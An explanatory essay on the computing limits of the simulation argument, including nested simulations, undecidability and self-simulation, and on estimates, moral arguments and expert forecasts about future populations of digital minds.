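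Large quantum computers would be harder to fake. Aaronson suggested, in the comments on his post, that testing whether our world computes quantum mechanics only approximately and as needed could be one of the main scientific reasons to build them. The test would have to be demanding. By standard security estimates, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes an ordinary computer about 2^112 steps, or 5 × 10^33. Bostrom's planet-sized machine could do that in five billionths of a second, so a quantum computer that broke today's common encryption by factoring such a number would be no evidence against a simulator with that machine. A 15,360-bit number takes about 2^256 steps, which would take the same machine 4 × 10^27 years. Factoring one would be strong evidence against a simulator limited to ordinary computers and our physics, unless it had a much better algorithm.

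Simulators with quantum computers couldn't freely inspect the whole simulation to see who was about to look at what, because measuring a quantum system generally disturbs it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think the simulators could still tell, because human thoughts almost certainly depend on large-scale, highly redundant information that a small sample would reveal.

### A formula with the surroundings included

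Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's formula for the simulated share resembles Bostrom's but counts individual people instead of civilisations. It builds up as follows:

1. A person in an advanced civilisation controls M kilograms of computing matter that performs D operations per second per kilogram. If a brain needs P operations per second, that person can run R = M × D ÷ P minds in real time.
2. Only a fraction f_Civ of all the people in the civilisation's history have such power, and they devote a fraction f_Ded of it to simulated minds. The capacity per real person, averaged over that history, is G = f_Civ × f_Ded × R.
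3. Simulating a person's surroundings takes C times as much computing as simulating the person's mind. The number of people is therefore smaller by a factor of 1 + C.
4. Each operation in the simulation takes more than one physical operation. If e is the fraction that remains after this loss, the number of simulated people per real person is

r = G × e ÷ (1 + C)

and the simulated share of all people is r ÷ (1 + r).

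For R, they suppose that the civilisation can use a billionth of the 10^50 operations per second that physics allows a kilogram of matter. A computer with the mass of a human brain could then run 1.4 × 10^25 minds. The assumed speed is optimistic, at about ten times what Lloyd estimated for ordinary matter.

C depends on what the simulation is for. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard expect worlds built for games or tourism to have simple physics that takes little computation. Simulators doing research would prefer physics like their own, because what they learned would apply to their own world. With on-demand rendering, C would then rise whenever the simulated people did delicate experiments.

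Suppose that G is 10^12, e is 0.1 and the surroundings cost 1,000 times as much as a mind. Then

r = 10^12 × 0.1 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 10^8

and all but about one person in 100 million is simulated. Bostrom's assumption of cheap surroundings could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without doing his argument any harm. But if the simulator has to follow every atom in the Earth, C is about 2 × 10^39, and there are practically no simulated people at all.

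### Simulations within simulations

So far the simulated people have no advanced computers of their own. If their civilisation develops as the real one did, they will eventually have the same capacity as the simulators, enough for G minds per person. Those computers are part of the simulated world, so the simulators have to supply the computing for everything that runs on them. The surroundings of an average simulated person then cost at least G times as much as the person's mind:

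C ≥ G

Putting this into the formula gives

r = G × e ÷ (1 + C) < G × e ÷ G = e

G cancels out, however large it is. The simulators have enough computing to run G minds for each real person, but every simulated person now uses at least that much, and some is lost to inefficiency. With an efficiency of 0.1, there is less than one simulated person for every ten real ones.

Deeper levels don't change this much. If each level has r times as many people as the one above, the total population is the real population multiplied by 1 + r + r² + ..., a sum less than 1 ÷ (1 − r). The simulated share is therefore less than r, and so less than e. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard doubt that even an advanced civilisation could get e above one half for quantum computing. If simulated people also use their computers for other things, the limit falls to f_Ded × e. If 1% of computing goes to simulations and the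 efficiency e is 0.1, at most one person in a thousand is simulated.

The table shows the effect when G is 10^12 and e is 0.1. The first column leaves out the computation needed for the simulated people's own simulations.

| Cost of surroundings, in minds | Simulated people per real person, without nesting | With nesting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^11 | Just under 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10^8 | Just under 0.1 |
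| 10^11 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 × 10^39 | 5 × 10^-29 | 5 × 10^-29 |

This result is odd because simulations within simulations add people at the lower levels. But each first-level civilisation then needs so much computing that the simulators can run far fewer of them. Running the simulation more slowly doesn't help, because the same number of lives still takes the same total amount of computing.

### Ending simulations before they nest

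Bostrom replies that simulators could stop simulated civilisations from using too much computing, or end a simulation soon after its civilisation starts to do so. He adds that ending a simulation needn't mean ending the lives of the people in it. Most civilisations would then be what he calls "leaf nodes", which are simulated but never run real simulations of their own.

This reply removes the assumption that produces the cap. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard allow that the quantities in their formula could differ between levels, but they use averages in order to see what happens when all levels are similar. The same G then stands for what the simulators can run and for what the simulated people will run. With separate symbols, the formula becomes

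r = G_real × e ÷ (1 + C + G_sim)

where C again leaves out the nested simulations. If the simulators keep G_sim at zero, r goes back up to 10^8 in the example.

The simulators don't have to be strict, because simulated people outnumber real ones as long as G_sim stays below about 10^11, or a tenth of the real people's capacity. They could also restrict only some of their simulations. If they used 1% of their budget for simulations that they stopped in time, these alone would contain a million simulated people for every real person, whatever happened in the rest.

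Stopping early is also a natural choice for an ancestor simulation, which covers the period before people become posthuman. Some simulators might want to see what happens afterwards, as Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard expect. But in the example, simulating a civilisation that runs its own simulations takes about a billion times as much computing per person. Simulators would need an unusually strong interest in the later stages to devote nearly all their computing to them.

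The cap is therefore a good objection to the popular picture of endless nested simulations, each as rich as the last, but a weak one to Bostrom's argument. His reply has the awkward consequence that anyone who accepts it and thinks we are probably simulated should also expect that our descendants will never run ancestor simulations.

### Undecidability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer could simulate our universe. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues believe that some physical facts are unprovable in this way, possibly including the microscopic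 states of black holes. They propose that nature contains a non-algorithmic kind of truth, which a simulation would miss because a simulation is an algorithm.

They support this with questions in physics that no algorithm can answer in every case. One is whether a quantum material has an energy gap, a minimum energy needed to lift it out of its lowest-energy state.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that the objection rests on confusing what a system can prove with what it can do. No program can determine, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether the pattern will eventually settle down, but anyone with squared paper can work out the next step. A simulator only has to produce each step, not prove where the steps will lead. The objection would succeed only if nature had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and Redden notes there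 is no evidence of this.

The reply seems right. The proof about energy gaps concerns infinitely large materials, and a computer with enough time could calculate the gap of any finite piece. Even if some of our physics were uncomputable, a program could still print the record of any experiment, because every such record is finite.

The dispute also has no bearing on how much computing a simulation would take. If Redden is right, a program that simulates our universe could exist, but it might still need far more operations than any computer could perform.

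### A universe that simulates itself

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), David Wolpert proves that a universe could in principle contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself. He assumes that a program can calculate how the universe changes, and that the computer can run any program and add as much memory as it needs.

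Wolpert uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to avoid an infinite regress in which each simulated computer has to simulate another. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the universe after time t if the world outside the computer starts in state w and the computer starts with program n. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program n* that calculates g(t, w, n*) when given w. In effect, the program can reconstruct its own text and use it as data, so it doesn't need to contain an endless series of copies.

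One of Wolpert's examples makes this easier to understand. The computer records the state of the outside world and then only counts until time t, so it can easily describe its own state then. It then calculates the state of the outside world at time t and adds this to the description of itself. Wolpert concedes that this is a mild form of cheating.

A computer simulating the universe that contains it always finishes computing the universe's state at time t after time t. If it finished by then, its memory at time t would have to hold a description of the whole universe, including that memory and everything outside it. The description would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible, so self-simulation can't be used to predict the future.

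According to Wolpert, the proof refutes the common claim that each level of simulation must be computationally weaker than the one above. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) adds that infinite chains of simulated universes are consistent with his theory. This is compatible with Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's result that each level has fewer operations available than the one above, because Wolpert's levels are equal in what they could compute with unlimited time and memory. Wolpert says he hasn't studied how much longer than t a self-simulation would take.

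A chain of nested simulations has to end if the number of operations is limited. Suppose that Bostrom's planet-sized computer runs for a billion years and that each level of simulation wastes nine tenths of its operations. The computer performs about 3 × 10^58 operations, enough for 2 × 10^21 human histories at the high end of his range for the brain. After 21 levels, too few are left for a single history. Neukart and colleagues also conclude that if every level has the same physics, and each computer is smaller than the universe it simulates, the resources run out and the chain stops unless somebody intervenes.

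Wolpert raises a different difficulty in calculating the probability that we are simulated. If we were simulating ourselves, we would be both the simulators and the simulated, and it isn't clear how many copies of us to count. This could be a serious problem for exact copies of a whole universe, but it matters much less for ancestor simulations, whose inhabitants differ from the people running them and can be counted separately. Exact copies may not be possible in our universe, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. Wolpert leaves open whether this rules out self-simulation at the quantum level.

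## Estimates and expert forecasts of digital populations

Simulated ancestors would be only one kind of digital mind. People could also copy living brains, or build minds that resemble no one, and run them as workers, companions or citizens. The largest estimates of their numbers come from dividing the computing power of whole galaxies by that of one brain. Estimates for the next few decades depend much more on what people will want digital minds for.

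### Bostrom's two totals

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how many lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, to contain 10^13 stars. He assumed that a computer powered by one star could do 10^42 operations per second, a figure from Bradbury, and that a brain needs 10^17:

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at a time

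If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay means 10^38 fewer lives. The figure for each star is reasonable, since the best conventional chips could do 10^41 to 10^42 FLOP/s using the Sun's output, though most stars are fainter than the Sun. Bostrom also estimated that the same stars could support 10^23 biological people, so his digital population is 10^15 times larger.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he instead counted every life that could ever be lived in the reachable universe. *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reprints the derivation:

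1. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10^20 stars before cosmic expansion carried the rest out of range.
2. Solar collectors around a star like the Sun would supply about 10^26 watts. Hardware close to the Landauer limit could use this to do 10^47 operations per second.
3. All the stars together would support about 10^67 operations per second. A typical star shines steadily for about 10^18 seconds, so the total is 10^85 operations.

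Bostrom assumed that an emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, or about 10^27 for a life of 100 subjective years. Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* gives the result as at least 10^58 lives. A century has 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so each life would actually need 3.2 × 10^27 operations and the total would be about 3 × 10^57 lives, a difference that hardly matters here.

The assumption about hardware matters much more. At 300 K, the Sun's output could power about 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures per second, so Bostrom's figure of 10^47 operations per second allows roughly one erasure per operation. He calls his efficiency assumptions "quite conservative" because reversible or colder computers could do better. But no conventional chip could come near 10^47, and using his earlier figure of 10^42 lowers the total by five orders of magnitude.

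| Operations per second for one mind | Lives, at 10^47 per star | Lives, at 10^42 per star |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15, Carlsmith's central estimate | 3 × 10^60 | 3 × 10^55 |
| 10^18, a spiking network | 3 × 10^57 | 3 × 10^52 |
| 10^25, including metabolism | 3 × 10^50 | 3 × 10^45 |
| 10^43, single molecules | 3 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^27 |

In the same book, Bostrom estimated that habitable planets could support about 10^35 biological lives. Digital lives outnumber these by at least ten orders of magnitude in the first three rows. If an emulation had to track individual molecules, it would be better to use the stars to keep biological people alive.

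Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* assumes 4 × 10^20 stars, 10^42 operations per second per star and 10^16 per brain, which gives 4 × 10^46 minds at a time. The article says that faithfully simulating a synapse probably takes more than 100 operations per second, which would lower the total, and that people probably use their brains' computing inefficiently, which would raise it. Commenters on the LessWrong post point out that expanding alien civilisations might claim many of the stars first. One suggests dividing by about a thousand, which is less than the difference between the table's two columns.

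### Hanson's economy of copied workers

A civilisation could have all this computing power and use very little of it for minds. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson explained why somebody might fill the computers with "ems", emulated people who work for a living.

Suppose a programmer earns $50 an hour and the hardware to run a copy of her costs $10 an hour. Anyone with the hardware can profit by running another copy, so the copies multiply and compete for work until their wage barely covers the $10. Most people might refuse to be copied on such terms, but a single skilled person who agrees can supply as many workers as the hardware allows. Hanson expected most ems to be copies of a few hundred very productive people.

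The cost of hardware therefore sets both the wage and the population. In a standard economic model where labour earns two thirds of all income, the wage is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of workers if the stock of buildings and machines stays fixed. Halving the hardware cost from $10 to $5 then allows eight times as many workers. The population could grow further as the workers built more machines.

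Hardware also determines how fast an em economy can grow. Today's economy can build a factory in a year or two, but a new worker takes about two decades to grow up. An em economy can manufacture its workers too, so it can grow as fast as its factories can produce output worth as much as themselves. Hanson thought it might double every month or so. By comparison, the world's AI computing power is growing 2.6-fold a year, doubling about every nine months.

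Brain emulation is still far too expensive to start this process, because simulating one human brain takes far more hardware than running an AI system such as GPT-6 Astra. The economics of cheap copies therefore applies to AI systems well before ems, but the AI systems that do the work may not be minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) contrasts Hanson's world with one in which specialised tools do most of the thinking and show little personality or agency. Wages could fall just as far in that world without a large population of digital minds.

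Hanson also assumes that nobody stops the copying. A government could limit the number of copies or set a minimum wage for them. It would have to persuade other governments to do the same, since a country that allowed unlimited copying would soon have a much larger economy.

### How many by 2050

Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated digital mind populations up to 2050 by asking what people would use digital minds for. He defines digital minds by how they appear, which avoids having to settle whether they are conscious. He scores systems from 1 to 3 on each of five traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and flexible intelligence. A system's "mindedness" is its total score squared, then divided by 225. A virtual friend that scores 14 out of 15 gets 196/225, or 0.87.

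He estimated demand for each use from the number of potential customers and how quickly they might adopt it. Separately, he estimated supply by projecting the world's AI computing power and assuming a small share of it runs digital minds.

| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, median | 4.8 million | 250 million |
| Demand, 97.5th percentile | 2.3 billion | 20 billion |
| Supply, using 0.01% of computing, moderate growth | 44 million | 530 million |

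Shiller concludes that computing is unlikely to be a hard limit, because supply would meet demand for most purposes. What people feel comfortable with may matter more. Companions and assistants make up most of the population in his median forecast. The average is much higher because a few unlikely scenarios include enormous numbers of digital employees or simulated people.

His conclusion about supply depends on how much computing each mind needs. His benchmark was Llama-2 7B, a small language model with 7 billion parameters. It needs about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so at ten tokens a second it uses 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 7,000 times less than Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. If a digital mind needed as much computing as a brain, supplying 44 million of them in 2030 would take most of the world's AI computing power instead of 0.01%.

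### From large totals to moral priorities

Bostrom concluded from his totals that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of colonizing space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes only about 1% of the available time, while extinction wastes all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

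Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people make today. They base this on the size of the future, and think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24. That figure depends on some chance of space settlement or digital minds.

Their argument can work with far fewer future lives. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. If the future holds 10^24 lives, the project saves 10^18 of them on average. If it holds only 10^14, the project still saves 100 million on average, at $10 each, whereas the best health charities spend thousands of dollars to save a life. The argument can therefore work without digital minds, though including them makes it more extreme.

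*How many lives does the future hold* (Newberry, 2021) estimates 10^14 future lives if humanity stays on Earth, assuming 11 billion people per century for a million years. Its larger scenarios include the "affectable universe", the part of the universe that people could ever influence.

| Where people live | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
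| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Newberry estimates digital populations from energy rather than computing operations. He assumes that 1% of the available sunlight powers digital minds and that each uses about 20 watts, as a human brain does. That power figure is much more cautious than the one in *Superintelligence*, where each emulation uses about 0.004 watts. At the energy-efficiency limit for conventional chips, 20 watts would provide about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is enough for a mind at Carlsmith's central estimate but not for one that needs 10^18 FLOP/s.

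The table overstates the advantage of digital life in the Milky Way. Newberry says he multiplied the Solar System's capacity, 2 × 10^19 biological people, by the number of stars in the galaxy. With 10^11 stars, that gives 2 × 10^30 biological people, not the 10^25 he states. After this correction, the galaxy could support about 5,000 times as many digital people as biological ones, the same ratio as in the Solar System.

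His overall estimate is about 10^30 expected lives. He adds that even a very sceptical reader should expect 10^28, but the sceptic's inputs don't seem to support this. The sceptic assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System, no chance of going further, and a trillionth of all resources going to digital minds that are a billion times as efficient as people. Multiplying these out gives about 10^23 lives, nearly all biological.

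Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could have very strong moral claims on resources, either because a small amount could support a great many of them or because each could benefit far more than a person. At 0.004 watts per mind, the 20 watts that one human brain uses could run 5,000 digital minds. Someone who counted every mind equally would then have to favour the digital ones, perhaps at the expense of human survival.

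Present hardware reverses the comparison, since an emulation that needs 10^18 FLOP/s would use 700 kilowatts on H100s, as much as 35,000 human brains. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people may be able to avoid the conflict. If humans kept even one ten-thousandth of the resources of a civilisation that had spread through space, they could be far richer than they are now, and the digital minds would lose almost nothing.

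### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives matter as much as present ones, but disputes the calculations based on that assumption. He argues that a large future is valuable only if humanity survives long enough to have it, and that reducing today's risk does not reduce the risk in later centuries.

Suppose that each century contains v lives and carries a risk r of extinction. Humanity then survives for 1/r centuries on average, so getting through this century is worth v/r lives. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through it by f × r. Its value is

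f × r × v/r = f × v

Eliminating all risk this century is worth one century of lives, whether the risk in each century is 1% or 20%, because the risk cancels out. With 11 billion lives per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth saves about 1.1 billion lives on average. That is still a lot, but far less than a tenth of 10^14, let alone of 10^58.

Thorstad also objects to multiplying a small change in the chance of survival by the whole of a long future. Bostrom calculated that raising the chance of a billion-year future on Earth by one in 100 million would save 100 million lives. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the risk would have to average less than two in a million per century. The experts Newberry cites put the risk for this century at between 1% and 20%.

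The usual reply is that this is an unusually dangerous period. If humanity gets through it, better institutions or settlements on other planets could make later centuries much safer. Even a small chance of this can account for most of the expected length of the future. A 1% chance that the risk soon falls to one in a million per century adds about 10,000 centuries, or 10^14 lives. Newberry similarly argues that lasting safety could add hundreds of millions of years to the expected future, far more than the expected million years that extinction could remove. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people can affect which kind of long-lasting society emerges, which matters even if they can't affect how long it lasts.

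Thorstad answers that longtermists need to show that the risk will fall so far and stay that low. This is a fair demand, since many longtermists also believe that new technology is making the world more dangerous.

Digital minds make a large difference to this dispute because they could greatly increase the number of lives per century. Suppose the risk stays at 17% per century and people need a thousand years to surround the Sun with computers. They have about a 16% chance of surviving that long and, if they do, can expect about five more centuries. By Bostrom's figures, the computers could run 10^29 minds at a time, so the expected total is nearly 10^29 lives. Constant risk reduces the expected totals for the wider universe to almost nothing, because settling it would take billions of years, but computers around one star would still add more expected lives than biological people could on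 Earth.

For this reason, Thorstad's point about population seems more important for digital minds. The number of people the Earth could support has never determined how many live on it, and birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to keep their populations steady. Longtermist estimates usually assume that people or digital minds will fill the available space. Hanson's economics gives a reason to expect this if copying is cheap and nobody restricts it, while Shiller's forecasts assume that people will make only as many minds as they have a use for.

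The doomsday argument is a more general challenge to large totals. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If 3 × 10^57 people will ever live, the chance that a randomly chosen one is among the first 100 billion is about 3 in 10^47, so our early position seems to be evidence for a much smaller total. Newberry replies that the Self-Indication Assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, exactly cancels this effect but also strengthens the case that we are simulated.

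### What counts as one mind

All these totals assume that minds can be counted, which is harder for programs than for people. If a company runs one language model for a million customers, it might be running one mind, a million, or none. Shiller counts roles as users see them, so a single cluster of chips running a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred minds. He expects a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week, so a billion of them would mean about 36 million running at any one time.

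Bostrom's totals avoid part of this problem because they count subjective time. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast needs a thousand times as many operations per second and experiences a thousand years in each calendar year, so 10^85 operations support the same number of subjective centuries at any speed. But if an experience matters in proportion to how long it lasts in clock time, running minds faster adds nothing to their welfare.

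Philosophers also disagree about whether exact copies of a mind have separate experiences. If two computers run the same mind with the same inputs, so that their states match at every step, some think only one experience occurs, since nothing distinguishes the two. Bostrom has argued that two occur. If the universe is large enough, every possible experience probably occurs somewhere already, and the one-experience view would then imply that creating another mind in agony does no harm, which is hard to accept.

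The second view also has difficulties. If every wire and transistor of a computer were sliced lengthwise, the result would be two thinner computers running side by side. One mind would have become two, but no physical event during the slicing obviously creates the second. The amount of experience might have to increase gradually, or depend on how thick the wires are.

Bostrom imagined in *Superintelligence* that an AI trying to produce as much pleasure as possible might have many minds share most of their computing machinery, or might replace repeated calculations with stored answers. Dividing total operations by the operations needed for one emulation would then greatly undercount the minds. A commenter on the forum post *Digital minds are most of what matters* expects agents with different goals to do best by building one agent that serves them all. If so, counting minds by their goals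 might give a very small number.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts to forecast the growth of digital populations. They left open what counts as one mind because they could not find a suitable rule. Instead, they asked about "collective welfare capacity", meaning how much all digital minds together could benefit or suffer, compared with a given number of humans. This avoids counting individual minds but requires a way to compare a machine's feelings with a person's.

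### Whether the hardware has to be right

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, conflicts with Bostrom's assumption of substrate-independence, which implies that the right program is conscious on any suitable computer. Under the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Tononi calls the amount of this integration Φ (phi).

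Each neuron in the brain exchanges signals with thousands of others, often in loops, while each transistor in an ordinary processor connects directly to only a few others, and the processor works in small steps. Tononi and his colleagues argue that such a machine breaks up into many tiny systems, each with very little Φ, their measure of consciousness, and that changing its program doesn't change this. If they are right, a perfect emulation of a person on such a machine would talk about its feelings without having any.

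If the theory is right, FLOP/s are the wrong measure for estimating how many conscious minds computers could support. An H100 would add none, and 10^85 operations on similar hardware would produce no conscious lives. Neuromorphic chips might support conscious minds if their physical connections matched those of a brain. The simulation argument would also fail, unless the simulators had built such hardware.

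Aaronson has shown that a large grid of simple logic gates, connected in the right way, would have more Φ than a human brain while doing nothing useful. Tononi accepts the theory's implication that such a grid would be conscious, but many other researchers take that implication as a reason to reject the theory.

Chalmers has a well-known argument for the opposite view. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, so if consciousness depends on biology, it must fade or vanish while the person keeps insisting that nothing has happened. This seems implausible, but defenders of integrated information theory can accept it. They would also point out that chips wired like neurons are very different from a program on a conventional computer.

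### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to consider only those with at least roughly the same capacity for welfare as a typical human.

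The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. Of the 66 who answered the second question, eight put the chance below 50%.

| Digital minds created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The overall median combines groups whose estimates differed widely. For 2040, the median was about 50% among researchers on digital minds and among AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to establish much, but they have the most practice at estimating probabilities.

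Participants then had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040 and estimate how quickly the digital population's capacity for welfare would grow.

| Equivalent number of humans | Median years after the first digital mind | Mean years, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 497.6 |

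The means are much higher because a few people expected growth to take centuries or longer. The medians are short partly because of the scenario. If engineers can create a digital mind by 2040 with ordinary machine learning, doing so is probably not very hard, and the chips used for training could run many copies at once.

One argument from the participants is that if a digital mind needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a trillion of them need 10^27, and "effective" computing power might grow that much in time. But a trillion H100s would use about 6,000 times the average power that the International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. Even the best possible conventional chips would need about 30 times that expected power. A trillion digital minds is therefore plausible within ten years only with enormous growth in electricity supply, or with better algorithms that greatly reduce the computing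 each mind needs. A billion minds running on H100s would need only about six times the power expected for 2030.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They found participants through research groups on digital minds, academic networks and AI policy organisations, and people who think the subject is misguided had little reason to take part. Their results show what experts interested in the subject believed in early 2025, and why. Nobody can check how accurate such experts are, because there is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences, and people may still disagree in 2100 about whether the forecasts came true.

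Larger samples don't solve that problem. Caviola and Saad cite another 2025 survey, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, which was larger and more representative. AI researchers and the American public gave the same median estimate, 2050, for the year by which there is a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. Since their median matched the public's, the researchers' expertise probably does little to help them predict when machines will become conscious.
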